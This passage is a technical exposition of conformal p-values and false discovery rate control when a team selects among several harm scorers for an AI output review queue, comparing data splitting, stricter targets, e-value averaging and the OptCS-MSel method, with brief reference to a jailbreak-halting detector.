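If the team settled on its K candidates before seeing any labels, the damage has a limit. Let FDP₁ be the false discovery proportion that the first scorer would produce if the team ran BH with it alone, and so on up to FDP_K. The chosen scorer is one of the K, and no proportion is negative, so

FDP of the chosen scorer ≤ FDP₁ + FDP₂ + … + FDP_K

Each scorer on the list was fixed in advance, so the theorem for fixed scorers applies to each and bounds its average at q. Averaging both sides gives

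FDR ≤ K × q

For five scorers and q = 0.10, the ceiling is 0.50. It holds for any way of choosing from the list, including the greedy rule, and even for a team that reads all five queues before picking one. But it allows one flag in two to be false, when the team wanted at most one in ten. With ten or more candidates at q = 0.10, the ceiling reaches 1 and no longer limits the share of false flags.

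The real rate can come close to the ceiling. In a batch of 20 outputs that are all benign, any flag makes the FDP 1. Suppose a team has five useless scorers whose scores are independent of one another. With 199 calibration outputs and q = 0.10, each scorer on its own flags something in exactly one such batch in ten. A greedy team flags nothing only if all five scorers flag nothing, so it flags something in 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, of batches.

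Choosing among the same five scorers would do almost no harm on all-benign batches of 1,000. BH would have to flag at least 50 outputs to flag any, and 50 benign outputs almost never outscore all 199 calibration outputs by chance. The risk returns when a batch contains enough harmful outputs to reach that minimum. For example, a batch might contain 60 harmful outputs that all five scorers rank above every benign output. With a scorer fixed in advance, the queue holds those 60 and about five false flags, and the false-flag rate is about 7 percent. If the scorers make independent mistakes on benign outputs and the team keeps the one that flags most, the queue holds about 12 false flags, and the rate rises to just over 15 percent. The team catches no additional harmful outputs this way, because each scorer already catches all 60.

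### Why small p-values are the fragile part

More calibration data usually reduces the inflation, because chance differences between the scorers average out. Bai and Jin consider a fixed list of candidates, one of which would flag more than the others in the long run. They prove that as the labelled set and the batch grow together, the probability that the greedy rule picks this candidate approaches 1. The greedy team then almost always uses the scorer it could have named in advance, so its false-flag rate can exceed q by at most the probability of picking a different one.

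This limit is less reassuring when harm is rare. In the limit, BH's cutoff is far down the ranking of calibration scores, so many calibration outputs together determine it, but when harm is rare, it may depend on only the top one or two.

The table below shows the difference for five scorers that catch harm equally well and make independent mistakes on benign outputs. For each row, the team keeps the scorer that gives the most outputs in a very large batch a p-value at or below the row's value. Each entry is the chance that a benign output then gets a p-value that low.

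| p-value at or below | Scorer fixed in advance | Pick of five, 199 benign labels | Pick of five, 1,999 benign labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 54% | 51% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 6.9% | 5.6% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 0.0005 | 0.05% | not possible | 0.11% |

Choosing the scorer on the calibration labels hardly matters at p = 0.5, even with 199 labels. At p = 0.005, it more than doubles the error with 199 labels and raises it by about 40 percent with ten times as many. But the larger calibration set also makes a smaller p-value possible, 0.0005, which occurs more than twice as often as it should.

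For the smallest possible p-value, the inflation factor with K scorers is close to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, however many labels the team has. That is 2.3 for five scorers, 3.0 for 11 and 3.8 for 24. Adding labels doesn't reduce the factor because getting the smallest p-value depends only on whether an output scores above the highest-scoring calibration output. Even in a large calibration set, that highest score varies a lot from one scorer to another.

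The running example depends heavily on this p-value because BH usually flags either only the outputs that have it or nothing. For a scorer fixed in advance, the chance that the actual false positive rate at that cutoff is more than twice the intended rate is about 13.5 percent. For a scorer picked from five, the chance is 1 − 0.865⁵, or 52 percent.

### Scorers fitted to the labels

The ceiling of Kq holds only if the team could have listed the scorers before seeing the labels. A scorer trained on the labels was not on any such list, so no ceiling of this kind applies to it.

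In an extreme case, a scorer could memorise the 199 benign calibration outputs, giving them a score of 0 and everything else a score of 1. It would make no mistakes on the 400 labelled outputs. But every output in the new batch would score higher than all 199 benign calibration outputs and get a p-value of 1/200. BH would then flag all 1,000 new outputs, and if 990 of them were benign, 99 percent of the flags would be false.

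Ordinary fine-tuning memorises much less, but the team's procedure can fail long before that extreme. Suppose 6 percent of fresh benign outputs outscore all 199 benign outputs in the training data. BH then flags about 59 benign outputs along with the 10 harmful ones, so about 86 percent of the flags are false. For a scorer independent of the calibration data, the chance that even 5 percent of fresh benign outputs outscore all 199 is about 1 in 27,000.

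A guard model trained on only part of the calibration set does less damage than one trained on all of it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, prove that fitting a score to some of the calibration cases can, in the worst case, shift a new case's rank by one for each case reused. Suppose a developer trained on 100 of the team's 199 benign outputs, and the guard model gives those 100 very low scores. Only the other 99 can still outscore a new output, so a benign new output gets the smallest p-value with probability 1/100 instead of 1/200. If the developer trained on all 199 and the guard model scores them all very low, the probability can be 1.

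Rewritten judge prompts fall between a fixed list of scorers and a trained model in how closely they can fit the labels. A few general sentences about fraud can't single out 199 particular outputs. But a prompt that quotes labelled outputs as worked examples gives the model their labels, so the team can't assume it will score those outputs as it would new ones.

### Greedy selection in experiments

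Bai and Jin ran the greedy rule 500 times each on simulated data, drug discovery datasets and AI-written radiology reports. They found a "drastic violation" of the FDR target in the simulations and large violations in both real applications, though they show the size of the overshoot only in graphs. In every experiment, they trained the candidate models on data separate from the calibration set, so the violations come from choosing among the candidates, not from models memorising the calibration labels.

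Bai and Jin simulated data in eight ways, using 100 calibration points and batches of 100, small enough for luck to matter a great deal. In four of the simulations, the greedy rule chose among 11 scores built on linear models that each used a random selection of the available features. Some of these models missed most of the features that mattered, so choosing well had a real benefit. In the other four, the rule chose among 24 scores of roughly equal quality. At a target of 0.10, the Kq ceiling would exceed 1 for either list, so it offers no protection.

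In drug discovery, the task was to shortlist compounds with a desirable property. Bai and Jin used five datasets of 902 to 17,180 drug candidates, chose from up to 17 deep learning models, and calibrated on a fifth of each dataset. The four smaller datasets had about 180 to 226 calibration points each, close to the team's 199. The greedy rule again exceeded its target by a wide margin, while a version with a corrected choice did not.

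The radiology experiment is the closest to the review queue, although selecting a report in that experiment means trusting it. Bai and Jin had 400 labelled reports, used 250 to train the candidate scorers and 150 for calibration, and then selected from 100 new reports. The greedy rule exceeded its target both with a list of 12 candidates of very different quality and with a list of 15 similar classifiers, which differed in their training method or in which measures of the model's uncertainty they used. Making the candidates similar in quality therefore doesn't make the choice safe, because the outcome depends more on luck when no candidate is clearly better.

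### The same bias in prediction sets

Liang, Zhu and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, study the problem for prediction sets. A prediction set is a range of values meant to contain the true answer with a stated probability, such as 90 percent, called its coverage. An answer falls outside the range when its conformal p-value is too small, so losing coverage is the same failure as getting too many small p-values.

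A team with several models will tend to prefer the one with the narrowest ranges. Liang and colleagues simulated picking that model and calibrating it on the same data with no correction. With 100 calibration points and 5,000 repetitions, this method lost significant coverage as the number of models grew. Their explanation, like Bai and Jin's, is that the choice uses the calibration points' scores but not the test point's, so the calibration and test points are no longer treated alike.

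The loss of coverage was smaller on real data about protein structure. With 400 models, 500 calibration points and a target of 90 percent, coverage was 88.1 percent, with a standard error of 0.4 points. The selected ranges had an average width of 13.56, compared with 14.01 for the best single model used throughout, because selection favoured models whose ranges happened to be too short on the calibration data. Many of the 400 models were variants of one another with slightly different settings, which probably helps to explain why coverage fell only about two points short of the target.

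Liang and colleagues also discuss a limit on the loss that Yachong Yang and Arun Kumar Kuchibhotla proved in 2024. For K models fixed in advance and n independent calibration points, coverage falls short of its target by at most about

(√(½ ln 2K) + 1/3) / √n

For the protein data, this limit allows a loss of nearly 10 percentage points, five times what Liang and colleagues measured. The limit grows very slowly with the number of models and shrinks as the calibration set grows, so choosing from a long list of candidates need not seriously harm a 90 percent prediction set when the calibration set is large.

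The formula is much less useful for a review queue. With five scorers and 199 benign outputs, it allows an error of nearly 10 percentage points. An intended miss rate of 10 percent could then become almost 20 percent, which is still an informative bound. But a benign output's chance of a p-value of 0.005 could rise from 0.5 percent to about 10 percent, 20 times the intended rate. When harm is rare, BH uses p-values about that small to decide what to flag, so a small loss of coverage in a prediction experiment isn't evidence that a team's review queue is safe.

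### When reuse goes unnoticed

Reusing calibration data doesn't always produce a visible failure. Yang and colleagues study decisions made in stages, such as setting stock levels along a supply chain, where only the cases that pass one stage matter for the next. One shortcut is to calibrate the next stage on the calibration cases that passed, including the case that set the previous threshold. In their inventory simulation, this gave coverage close to the target. They also built a small test in which the two stages rank cases in opposite orders. With 40 calibration cases and a target of 25 percent, the true coverage was 10/41, or 24.4 percent. The shortfall is tiny, but it shows that the inventory result depended on that problem and that the shortcut doesn't guarantee the target coverage.

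A review team can also have trouble finding out why its queue has too many false flags. If reviewers find that 15 percent of flags are false in batch after batch, when the target was 10 percent, the cause may be how the team chose its scorer or an unlucky calibration set. More batches would not show which, because every batch uses the same 199 benign outputs for calibration.

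## Separate data, a stricter target, or combining all the scorers

The team can restore its guarantee by choosing the scorer on some of its labelled outputs and calibrating it on others. If we hold the selection labels fixed, the scorer is fixed too, and it doesn't depend on the calibration labels or the new batch. The theorem for fixed scorers therefore bounds the false-flag rate at q. This bound holds for any selection labels, so it also holds on average over them.

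Using separate data for selection shrinks the calibration set. All 201 harmful outputs can be used for selection, because the benign-only p-value never uses them. But if 100 of the 199 benign outputs are also used for selection, only 99 remain for calibration. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/100, and 1/100 ≤ 0.10 × k/1,000 gives k ≥ 100. BH flags nothing until at least 100 new outputs outscore all 99, twice as many as with the full set.

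In the earlier batch, every scorer ranks all 60 harmful outputs above all 940 benign ones, but 60 is now too few for any to be flagged. At least 40 benign outputs must also outscore all 99 calibration outputs, which happens in about one batch in 60. Otherwise the queue is empty despite the perfect ranking.

If the team used only 50 benign outputs for selection and 149 for calibration, the minimum would fall to 67 flags. But even 100 benign outputs are not many for comparing scorers. If one scorer wrongly flags 2 percent of benign outputs and another 4 percent, and their mistakes are independent, the worse scorer will make fewer mistakes in about one in seven samples of 100.

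When harm is rare, it is better to use all 400 existing labels for selection and collect new ones for calibration. At 1 percent harm, labelling about 201 random outputs from the logs would supply another 199 benign ones and bring the minimum back to 50. Bai and Jin note that candidate scorers may come from arbitrary outside data, since only the calibration and new outputs need to be exchangeable. The scorer can therefore be chosen on a red-team collection or a public benchmark, although unrepresentative data may lead to a poor choice.

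### How researchers have divided their labels

Bai and Jin compared their own methods with several baselines that split the data. To choose among scorers that were already trained, they divided the calibration set into a quarter, a quarter and a half. They used one quarter as a small calibration set and the other as a mock batch. They then chose the scorer that flagged the most items in the mock batch and calibrated it on the unused half, which had 50 points in simulations with 100 calibration points. A variant took the selection labels from the training data instead, which kept the calibration set whole but left only half as much data for training the candidates.

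When training a single scorer, Bai and Jin split 500 labelled points, giving 75, 50 or 25 percent to training and the rest to calibration. When they trained several scorers and chose among them, they divided the points between training, selection and calibration in the ratios 1:1:2, 1:2:1, 2:1:1 and 1:1:1. The most powerful split varied across settings in the single-scorer simulations, and they conclude that the right ratio is hard to determine in practice. A team can't get around this by trying every ratio and keeping the one that gives the longest review queue, because that would be greedy selection among ratios instead of scorers.

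*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) splits its data carefully to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. It scores a conversation after every turn and halts it once the score looks dangerous enough. It calibrates the threshold on malicious conversations in which the first harmful turn is marked, choosing the least strict threshold that halts enough of them in time. The paper proves that a new malicious conversation then has at least a chosen probability, such as 90 percent, of being halted before the user sees a harmful reply. This guarantee bounds missed attacks rather than false flags, but it requires the same two conditions: the conversations must be exchangeable, and the score must be independent of the calibration data.

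Zhang and colleagues had many scores to choose from. They used up to seven existing classifiers, added a measure of how far a turn lies from its five nearest neighbours in a collection of benign turns, and tried several rules for combining the two signals. In each of their four fully synthetic datasets, they used 416 malicious conversations to calibrate the threshold, another 416 malicious and 420 benign ones to choose among the scores, and 208 of each kind for testing. The neighbours came from a separate set of 832 benign conversations.

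Zhang and colleagues compared the chosen version with the single classifiers at the point where each halted 5 percent of benign conversations. On attacks written by human red-teamers, against a model told to comply, 47.2 percent of attacks got past the chosen version, compared with 56.2 percent for the best classifier. With the model's default behaviour, the figures were 19.8 and 31.4 percent. On the synthetic datasets the gap was much smaller, between one and four test conversations out of 208, and on one of them the best classifier was ahead by one conversation. If Zhang and colleagues had chosen the version on the test conversations, gaps that small would not be evidence of a real difference. They also set the thresholds for this comparison using the test results, but advise users to fix the target probability beforehand.

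Splitting the data did them little harm because their guarantee concerns one threshold at a moderate level. A 90 percent guarantee is possible with only nine calibration conversations. In their tests the guarantee held with as few as 15, and results with 60 were very close to those with 416. The review team needs p-values far smaller than 0.10, so each calibration output it loses matters more.

### A stricter target for every scorer

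The team can also keep all its labels in one piece and pay for the choice with a lower target. It runs BH with each of its K scorers at level q/K and then keeps whichever queue it likes, for any reason. The proof takes one line, because choosing freely among K prespecified scorers multiplies the bound of each run by at most K:

FDR ≤ K × q/K = q

As before, the team must have listed the scorers before seeing the labels.

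With five scorers, each is run at a target of 0.02. Then 1/200 ≤ 0.02 × k/1,000 gives k ≥ 250, so a quarter of the batch must outscore all 199 benign calibration outputs before BH flags anything. A team that kept only 39 of its benign labels and ran one fixed scorer at 0.10 would face the same minimum. With five scorers, the team would need 999 benign labels to bring the minimum back down to 50. With two scorers, the minimum is 100, the same as after splitting the benign labels in half.

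The levels can differ as long as they add up to q and the team sets them in advance. For example, the team might give 0.06 to the scorer it expects to win and 0.01 to each of the other four. The expected winner would then need 84 outputs at the smallest p-value, and each of the others would need 500.

The team may even merge the five queues. The merged queue contains no more false flags than the five combined and is at least as long as any one of them, so its false discovery proportion is at most the sum of theirs, and the same bound holds. Keeping only the outputs that appear in every queue can break the bound. For example, if two queues of 50 outputs share only one output, and it is the only false flag in either queue, the overlap is 100 percent false even though each queue is 2 percent false.

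The reverse holds when the aim is to limit missed attacks. Zhang and colleagues need no correction for a rule that halts a conversation as soon as either of two scores raises an alarm, because a second alarm can only catch more attacks. Their rule that waits for both alarms does need a correction, so to catch 90 percent of attacks in time, each score must catch 95 percent on its own.

### Why correcting each output separately is not enough

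The team could correct the p-values instead of the target. It would take each output's smallest p-value among the five scorers, multiply it by five and run BH once at 0.10. Each corrected p-value is valid. It is t or less only if at least one of the five original p-values is t/5 or less, and for a benign output the probability of that is at most 5 × t/5 = t.

But BH also needs the p-values of different outputs to depend on one another in a favourable way. The proof for a fixed scorer relied on the number of flags never rising as a benign output moves down the ranking. With five scorers, the exchange that moves an output down one ranking may move it up another. Some of the other p-values then rise while others fall, so the number of flags can rise or fall. A benign output may therefore get its small p-value when few outputs are flagged, which is when a false flag makes up the largest share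 of the queue.

Benjamini and Yekutieli's 2001 paper also gives a version of BH that works under any dependence among the p-values. It divides the target by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 7.5 for a batch of 1,000. The team's target would drop from 0.10 to about 0.013. This version could never flag anything, because no corrected p-value can be lower than 5 × 1/200 = 0.025.

### Paying less for a restricted choice

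Dividing q by K is a correction that allows any choice among the K scorers. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei et al., 2025) shows, for prediction sets, that a more restricted choice needs a smaller correction. If each of K methods produces a set that misses the true answer with probability at most α, a user who always reports the smallest set may miss it with probability up to Kα.

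Hegazy and colleagues instead pick a set at random, favouring small ones. The user assigns each of the K methods a share in advance, such as 1/K, and no method's probability of being picked may exceed c times its share, whatever the data. If each method's set misses with probability at most α, the picked set misses with probability at most cα. With equal shares and c equal to K, the limit has no effect, so the rule always picks the smallest set, and each method must run at α/K to keep the overall miss probability at or below α. With equal shares and c equal to 2, the rule never picks from the larger half of the sets, and each method must run at α/2, however many methods there are.

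In the worst case the penalty is unavoidable. Hegazy and colleagues imagine that for every question one of K methods, chosen at random, gives an empty set while the rest give every possible answer. Each method misses with probability 1/K, but choosing the smallest set always misses because that set is the empty one. Even when they simulated independent methods, the miss rate after selection was almost exactly at the bound, especially with many methods.

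The same reasoning works for review queues, because a false discovery proportion, like a miss, is never negative. With five scorers and c = 2, the team would run each at 0.05 and need 100 outputs at the smallest p-value instead of 250. It would keep the longest queue with probability 40 percent, the second longest with 40 percent and the third longest with 20 percent. Because the choice is partly random, it may be hard to explain to a colleague whose scorer was not chosen.

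Hegazy and colleagues also tested a version that uses half of the calibration set to decide which model should handle each input and the other half to calibrate the resulting mixture, with no penalty factor. On one synthetic and three real datasets, with a target miss rate of 10 percent, their penalised rules missed less often than the target allowed, which made their prediction sets wider than necessary. The split version came close to the target and consistently gave the narrowest sets. This favours splitting, though here too the target was loose enough that half a calibration set was plenty.

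### Averaging the evidence of all the scorers

A team that can't decide between its scorers can combine them using *e-values*, an alternative to p-values in which large numbers are evidence against an output being benign. An e-value is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 when the output is benign. It is like the payout of a one-dollar bet that the output is harmful. If the output is benign, the bet doesn't make money on average, so a payout of 200 dollars would be surprising. Since the label of a new output is unknown, Lee and Ren (2026), in *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values*, count the payout as zero whenever the output is harmful and require the average payout, counted this way, to be at most 1.

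Bashari, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values*, compute e-values from calibration scores. With a threshold T, an output that scores below T gets zero, and an output that scores T or more gets

e = (n₀ + 1) / (1 + number of benign calibration outputs scoring at least T)

If T is above all 199 of the team's calibration scores, an output that scores at least T gets 200. If three calibration outputs score at least T instead, it gets 50.

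If the team fixes T in advance, a benign new output's e-value averages at most 1. When the new output is pooled with the 199 calibration outputs and N of the 200 scores reach T, the new output is among those N with probability N/200, and its e-value is then 200/N. The average is therefore exactly 1, or 0 if no score reaches T. Bashari and colleagues instead choose T from the data, with a rule much like BH. A single benign output's e-value may then average more than 1, but they prove that the expected e-values of all benign outputs in the batch add up to at most m, the batch size.

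That is enough for the *e-BH procedure*, which Wang and Ramdas (2020) introduced in *False discovery rate control with e-values*. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(qk), and flags the top k outputs. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) sets out the short proof. If e-BH makes R flags, every flagged output has an e-value of at least m/(qR), which means that 1/R ≤ q·e/m. Each false flag adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, so

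FDP ≤ (q/m) × (sum of the e-values of all benign outputs)

The expected sum is at most m, so the FDR is at most q. The proof makes no assumption about how the e-values depend on one another, which makes it possible to mix scorers.

For each output, the team takes a weighted average of its e-values under the five scorers, using weights that it fixed beforehand and that add up to 1. The expected value of a weighted average is the weighted average of the expected values, even when the scorers share the same calibration outputs and make related mistakes. So the averages meet the same condition as the original e-values. If the team instead gave all the weight to whichever scorer did best on the calibration labels, it would again be using the same labels twice.

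The largest of an output's five e-values is not a valid e-value. Dividing it by five makes it valid, but the result can never exceed the plain average, so there is no reason to use it.

### When averaging costs power

In the running example, e-BH requires an e-value of at least 10,000/k to flag k outputs. If T is above every calibration score for each scorer, the requirement for flagging an output depends on how many scorers rank it above all 199 benign calibration outputs.

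| Scorers that put the output above all 199 | Average e-value | Outputs with at least this average needed for any to be flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 50 |
| 4 | 160 | 63 |
| 3 | 120 | 84 |
| 2 | 80 | 125 |
| 1 | 40 | 250 |

Averaging loses no power compared with a scorer fixed in advance when all the scorers agree, but it loses as much as running every scorer at q/5 when only one of them detects the harm. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) describes the same effect, noting that averaging weakens all but the strongest signals because some of the e-values are zero.

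Averaging the scorers can also keep benign outputs out of the queue. In the batch with 60 harmful outputs that every scorer ranks on top, each of the 60 has an average e-value of 200, and e-BH flags them all. A benign output that tops one ranking by luck averages only 40 and is not flagged. If the scorers' errors on benign outputs are independent, the queue contains almost no false flags, whereas a single scorer fixed in advance would add about five. But if only one of the five scorers is good and the other four are useless, the 60 harmful outputs average about 40 and the queue is empty. A team with a strong favourite can give it a weight of 0.6. When only the favourite ranks the harmful outputs highly, this lowers the minimum number needed for any to be flagged from 250 to 84.

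The rule that sets T lowers it as far as possible while keeping the estimated false share of flags within a level that the team picks in advance. The FDR bound holds at any level, but some levels reduce power. At 0.10, the 60 harmful outputs would allow T to fall just below the highest calibration score. Their e-values would then halve to 100, and e-BH would need 100 of them to flag any. At 0.05, T stays above the highest calibration score and the 60 are enough.

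General formulas for turning p-values into e-values do much worse here. Wang and Ramdas mention, for example, 1/√p − 1, which turns the team's smallest p-value of 0.005 into an e-value of only 13. The team would need 761 such outputs in a batch of 1,000 to flag any. Bashari and colleagues give this poor performance as a reason for their construction.

Even with better e-values, e-BH often ends up far below its target FDR, according to *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024), so it flags less than it could. Wang and Ramdas themselves expect p-values to be more powerful when the assumptions behind the p-values hold. Plain BH is therefore the better default for a scorer that really was fixed in advance.

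Averaging can also make the result depend less on the random split, since a different split might have led the team to another scorer and another queue. Bashari and colleagues repeat the split, compute e-values each time and average them. In a small synthetic example with ten splits, they consistently flagged the same outliers. The team could repeatedly split its labels, each time choosing a scorer on one half and calibrating it on the other. Each scorer is independent of the half that calibrates it, so the average remains valid. But with about 99 benign outputs in each calibration half, no e-value can exceed 100, and the minimum queue is still 100 outputs.

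E-values sacrifice some power but give the team more freedom after it has seen the results. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) points out that the FDR bound also covers any smaller set of S flags whose e-values all exceed m/(qS), and that nothing similar holds for p-values. If 70 outputs have an e-value of 200 and the reviewers have time for 60, the team may drop any ten of them for any reason.

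Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, also let the user set the target after seeing the scores, for example to fill a fixed number of places. Their e-values don't depend on a level chosen beforehand, so the inequality behind e-BH holds for every target at once. The guarantee becomes that the ratio of the false discovery proportion to the chosen target is at most 1 on average. If a team always picks its target this way, its average target is only an approximate upper bound on its false-flag rate.

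## Choosing the scorer by a rule that treats calibration and new outputs alike

Splitting the benign labels in half doubled the smallest queue the team could get, and dividing the target by five multiplied the minimum by five. The team can avoid both increases by choosing the scorer and calibrating it on the same 199 benign outputs, and still bound the false-flag rate at 0.10. To do so, it needs a selection rule that uses the calibration outputs and the new output in the same way, so that the choice favours neither.

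### The two-output example, repaired

In the earlier example, the first scorer gave output A 0.3 and output B 0.5, and the second gave A 0.6 and B 0.2. When the team kept the scorer that rated the calibration output lower, the new output looked more harmful than the calibration output, whether the new one was A or B. Suppose the team instead keeps the scorer with the lower total across both outputs. Both totals are 0.8, and the team has decided that ties go to the first scorer.

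The team now keeps the first scorer in either order. If A is the calibration output, B scores higher and the p-value is 1/2. If B is the calibration output, A scores lower and the p-value is 1. The two orders are equally likely, so the p-value is 1/2 exactly half the time, which makes it valid.

The rule for breaking ties between scorers also has to ignore which outputs are calibration outputs and which are new. Breaking ties in favour of the scorer that rates the calibration output lower would bring back the original error, but breaking them by coin toss would not.

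The same argument works for any number of scorers and any rule that ignores which output is new and which is for calibration. Given a pair of outputs, such a rule picks the same scorer whichever of the two is new. That scorer ranks one output above the other, and the new output is equally likely to be either.

A low total is a bad criterion because a scorer that gave every output a zero would be chosen. The team wants the scorer that finds the most harm in the batch. But counting flags with ordinary p-values treats the two groups differently, because it uses the calibration outputs to compute p-values for the new outputs.

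### One trial for each new output

Bai and Jin get around this with a method they call OptCS-MSel. They state it for p-values that use labels of both kinds. Huo and colleagues prove a version for p-values computed from benign outputs alone, which is what the team needs, so the steps below take that form. There are n₀ benign calibration outputs, m new outputs and several scorers. The method runs a separate trial for each new output j:

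1. Put j into the calibration set as if a reviewer had labelled it benign. The pool now holds n₀ + 1 outputs.
2. For each scorer k, give every other new output i a trial p-value, and give j itself a trial p-value of zero.

trial p(i) = (number of pooled outputs scoring at least as high as i) / (n₀ + 1)

3. Run BH at level q on the m trial p-values. Call the number of flags R(j, k).
4. Let k(j) be the scorer with the largest R(j, k), and let R(j) be that largest number.
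5. Compute j's real p-value p(j) in the usual way, with scorer k(j) and the original calibration outputs.
6. Make j a candidate for flagging if p(j) ≤ q × R(j)/m.

A *pruning* step then selects the final flags from the candidates. The team draws one random number ξ between 0 and 1, finds the largest r for which at least r candidates have ξ × R(j) ≤ r, and flags the candidates that satisfy this inequality.

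The only difference between a trial p-value and an ordinary one is that the trial formula counts j in the pool instead of adding 1 for the output under test, so a trial p-value can be zero. The team uses the flags from the trials only to compare the scorers and to set j's threshold.

The method needs no retraining. With five scorers and 1,000 new outputs, it takes 5,000 runs of BH on scores that the team already has. Different outputs may get different scorers, but Bai and Jin warn against reading k(j) as the best scorer for output j. It is the scorer that flags the most outputs in the whole batch when j is treated as benign.

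### Three calibration outputs and two new ones

A, B and C below are benign calibration outputs, and D and E are new.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Scorer 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

With three calibration outputs, no p-value can be below 1/4, so the example uses a loose target of q = 0.5. BH flags both new outputs if both p-values are at most 0.5. Otherwise, it flags only an output whose p-value is at most 0.25. If the scorers tie, the rule picks scorer 1.

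A greedy team would run BH with each scorer. Under scorer 1, D gets 1/4 and E gets 1, so BH flags only D. Under scorer 2, D gets 1/4 and E gets 2/4, so BH flags both, and the team keeps scorer 2.

In D's trial, the pool is A, B, C and D. Under scorer 1, all four score at least as high as E, so E's trial p-value is 1 and BH flags only D. Under scorer 2, only B and D score at least as high as E, so E's trial p-value is 2/4 and BH flags both D and E. The rule therefore chooses scorer 2, and R(D) = 2. None of A, B and C reaches D's score of 0.8 under scorer 2, so p(D) = 1/4. This is below the threshold of 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.5, so D becomes a candidate.

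In E's trial, the pool is A, B, C and E. None of them reaches D's score under either scorer, so D's trial p-value is zero and BH flags both outputs whichever scorer is used. The tie-break selects scorer 1, under which A, B and C all score above E, so p(E) = 1 and E is not flagged.

D is now the only candidate, with R(D) = 2. The pruning step flags it if 2ξ ≤ 1, which happens half the time. If ties had gone to scorer 2, both trials would have chosen scorer 2, and the method would have flagged D and E regardless of ξ. In an example this small, the tie rule affects which outputs are flagged, so the team has to set it before looking at any scores.

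### Why the false-flag rate stays below the target

We pool a benign new output j with the 199 calibration outputs. Suppose we know the 200 pooled outputs and the other 999 new ones, but not which pooled output is j. We compute the trial p-values by counting over the whole pool, so they don't depend on which member is j. We can therefore work out R(j, k) for every scorer k, and from these values the winner k(j), the number R(j) and the threshold q × R(j)/m.

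Only j's place in the pool remains unknown. By exchangeability, j is equally likely to hold any of the 200 ranks under scorer k(j), so the chance that p(j) falls at or below the threshold is at most q × R(j)/m. Pruning ensures that a benign candidate adds at most 1/R(j) to the false discovery proportion on average. Multiplying the two gives at most q/m for each benign output, and summing over the m₀ benign outputs gives

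FDR ≤ q × m₀/m ≤ q

The proof for a fixed scorer required tracking the number of flags as j moved down the pool. Here the threshold stays the same as j moves, so that step is unnecessary.

We can add j with a benign label without knowing its true label, because the argument relies on that label being right only when j is benign. If j is harmful, the label is wrong, but a flag on j can't be a false flag. The wrong label can only reduce power, since one harmful output among 200 supposedly benign ones counts slightly against the scorers that rank it highly. Prediction sets don't allow this shortcut, so in full conformal prediction, the technique that Liang and colleagues build on, the analyst adds the new case with every possible answer in turn.

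Bai and Jin prove a more general theorem. It covers any way of producing scores and thresholds for j, as long as reordering the calibration outputs and j together leaves the threshold unchanged and only reorders the scores. Choosing the scorer by the number of flags is one application, and other criteria work too.

### From candidates to flags

If the team skips the pruning and runs BH on the 1,000 final p-values, BH's proof may not apply. Each p-value is valid, but they may come from different scorers, and exchanging one output can change the scorers that other outputs get. Nobody has shown that such p-values have the positive dependence that the proof requires.

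The weak point is that the threshold for j is set as if there will be about R(j) flags, so that a false one adds 1/R(j) to the false discovery proportion. If fewer outputs pass, a false flag adds more. In the small example, D passed because its trial had two flags, but it was the only output that passed. If D is benign, flagging it makes the false discovery proportion 1 instead of 1/2. Flagging it only half the time brings the average back to 1/2.

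William Fithian and Lihua Lei introduced this approach in 2022 under the name *conditional calibration*. It gives each p-value its own threshold and then prunes the resulting rejections. In their general setting, finding the thresholds often requires simulation. Bai and Jin get exact thresholds because exchangeability fixes the distribution of j's rank.

Bai and Jin prove the bound for three kinds of pruning. Homogeneous pruning uses one random ξ for the whole batch, as above. Heterogeneous pruning draws a separate ξ for each output. Deterministic pruning sets ξ to 1, so an output stays flagged only if the final number of flags is at least R(j). The deterministic version avoids random draws but never flags more outputs than either random version. In the simulations it had less power, left part of the permitted false-flag rate unused and usually varied most from run to run. Homogeneous pruning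 generally varied least, and Bai and Jin recommend it.

Pruning removes nothing when every trial chooses the same scorer. The proofs imply that the candidates are then exactly the outputs BH would flag with that scorer, and that R(j) equals the number of candidates for every candidate j.

Skipping the pruning may matter little in practice. Huo and colleagues compared plain BH with conditional calibration at seven sample sizes in one simulation and found negligible differences in false-flag rate and power. They therefore report plain BH in their main results, although their proof covers only the version with conditional calibration.

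### What the choice costs

The method keeps all 199 benign outputs for calibration, so an output can become a candidate once R(j) reaches 50, the same minimum as for a scorer fixed in advance.

Suppose a batch has 60 harmful outputs. One of the five scorers ranks them all above every benign output, and the other four are useless. The rule chooses the good scorer in nearly every trial, so the review queue is the same as that scorer would produce alone, with the 60 harmful outputs and about five false flags. Averaging e-values with equal weights flagged nothing in this example.

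Suppose that all five scorers rank the 60 harmful outputs on top and make independent mistakes on benign ones. Greedy selection produced about 12 false flags in this case. Under the new method, a benign output j that outscores all 199 calibration outputs under one lucky scorer weakens that scorer in j's own trial. Another output counts as a flag in that trial only if its trial p-value is at most 1/200, so at most one pooled output may score as high as it does. Under the lucky scorer, j takes that one place. Under the other four it usually doesn't, so the trial tends to choose one of them, and j's score is usually unremarkable under that scorer.

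In a rough calculation, the greedy winner leads by enough to survive these trials in about three batches in ten, and the queue then holds the 60 harmful outputs and about 17 false flags. In the other seven, only the 60 harmful outputs become candidates. Their R(j) is nearer 70, so homogeneous pruning keeps them all about 87 percent of the time and otherwise leaves the queue empty. Deterministic pruning would empty the queue in all seven. With homogeneous pruning, the false-flag rate over many batches is about 6 percent, and the team catches roughly nine-tenths of the harmful outputs.

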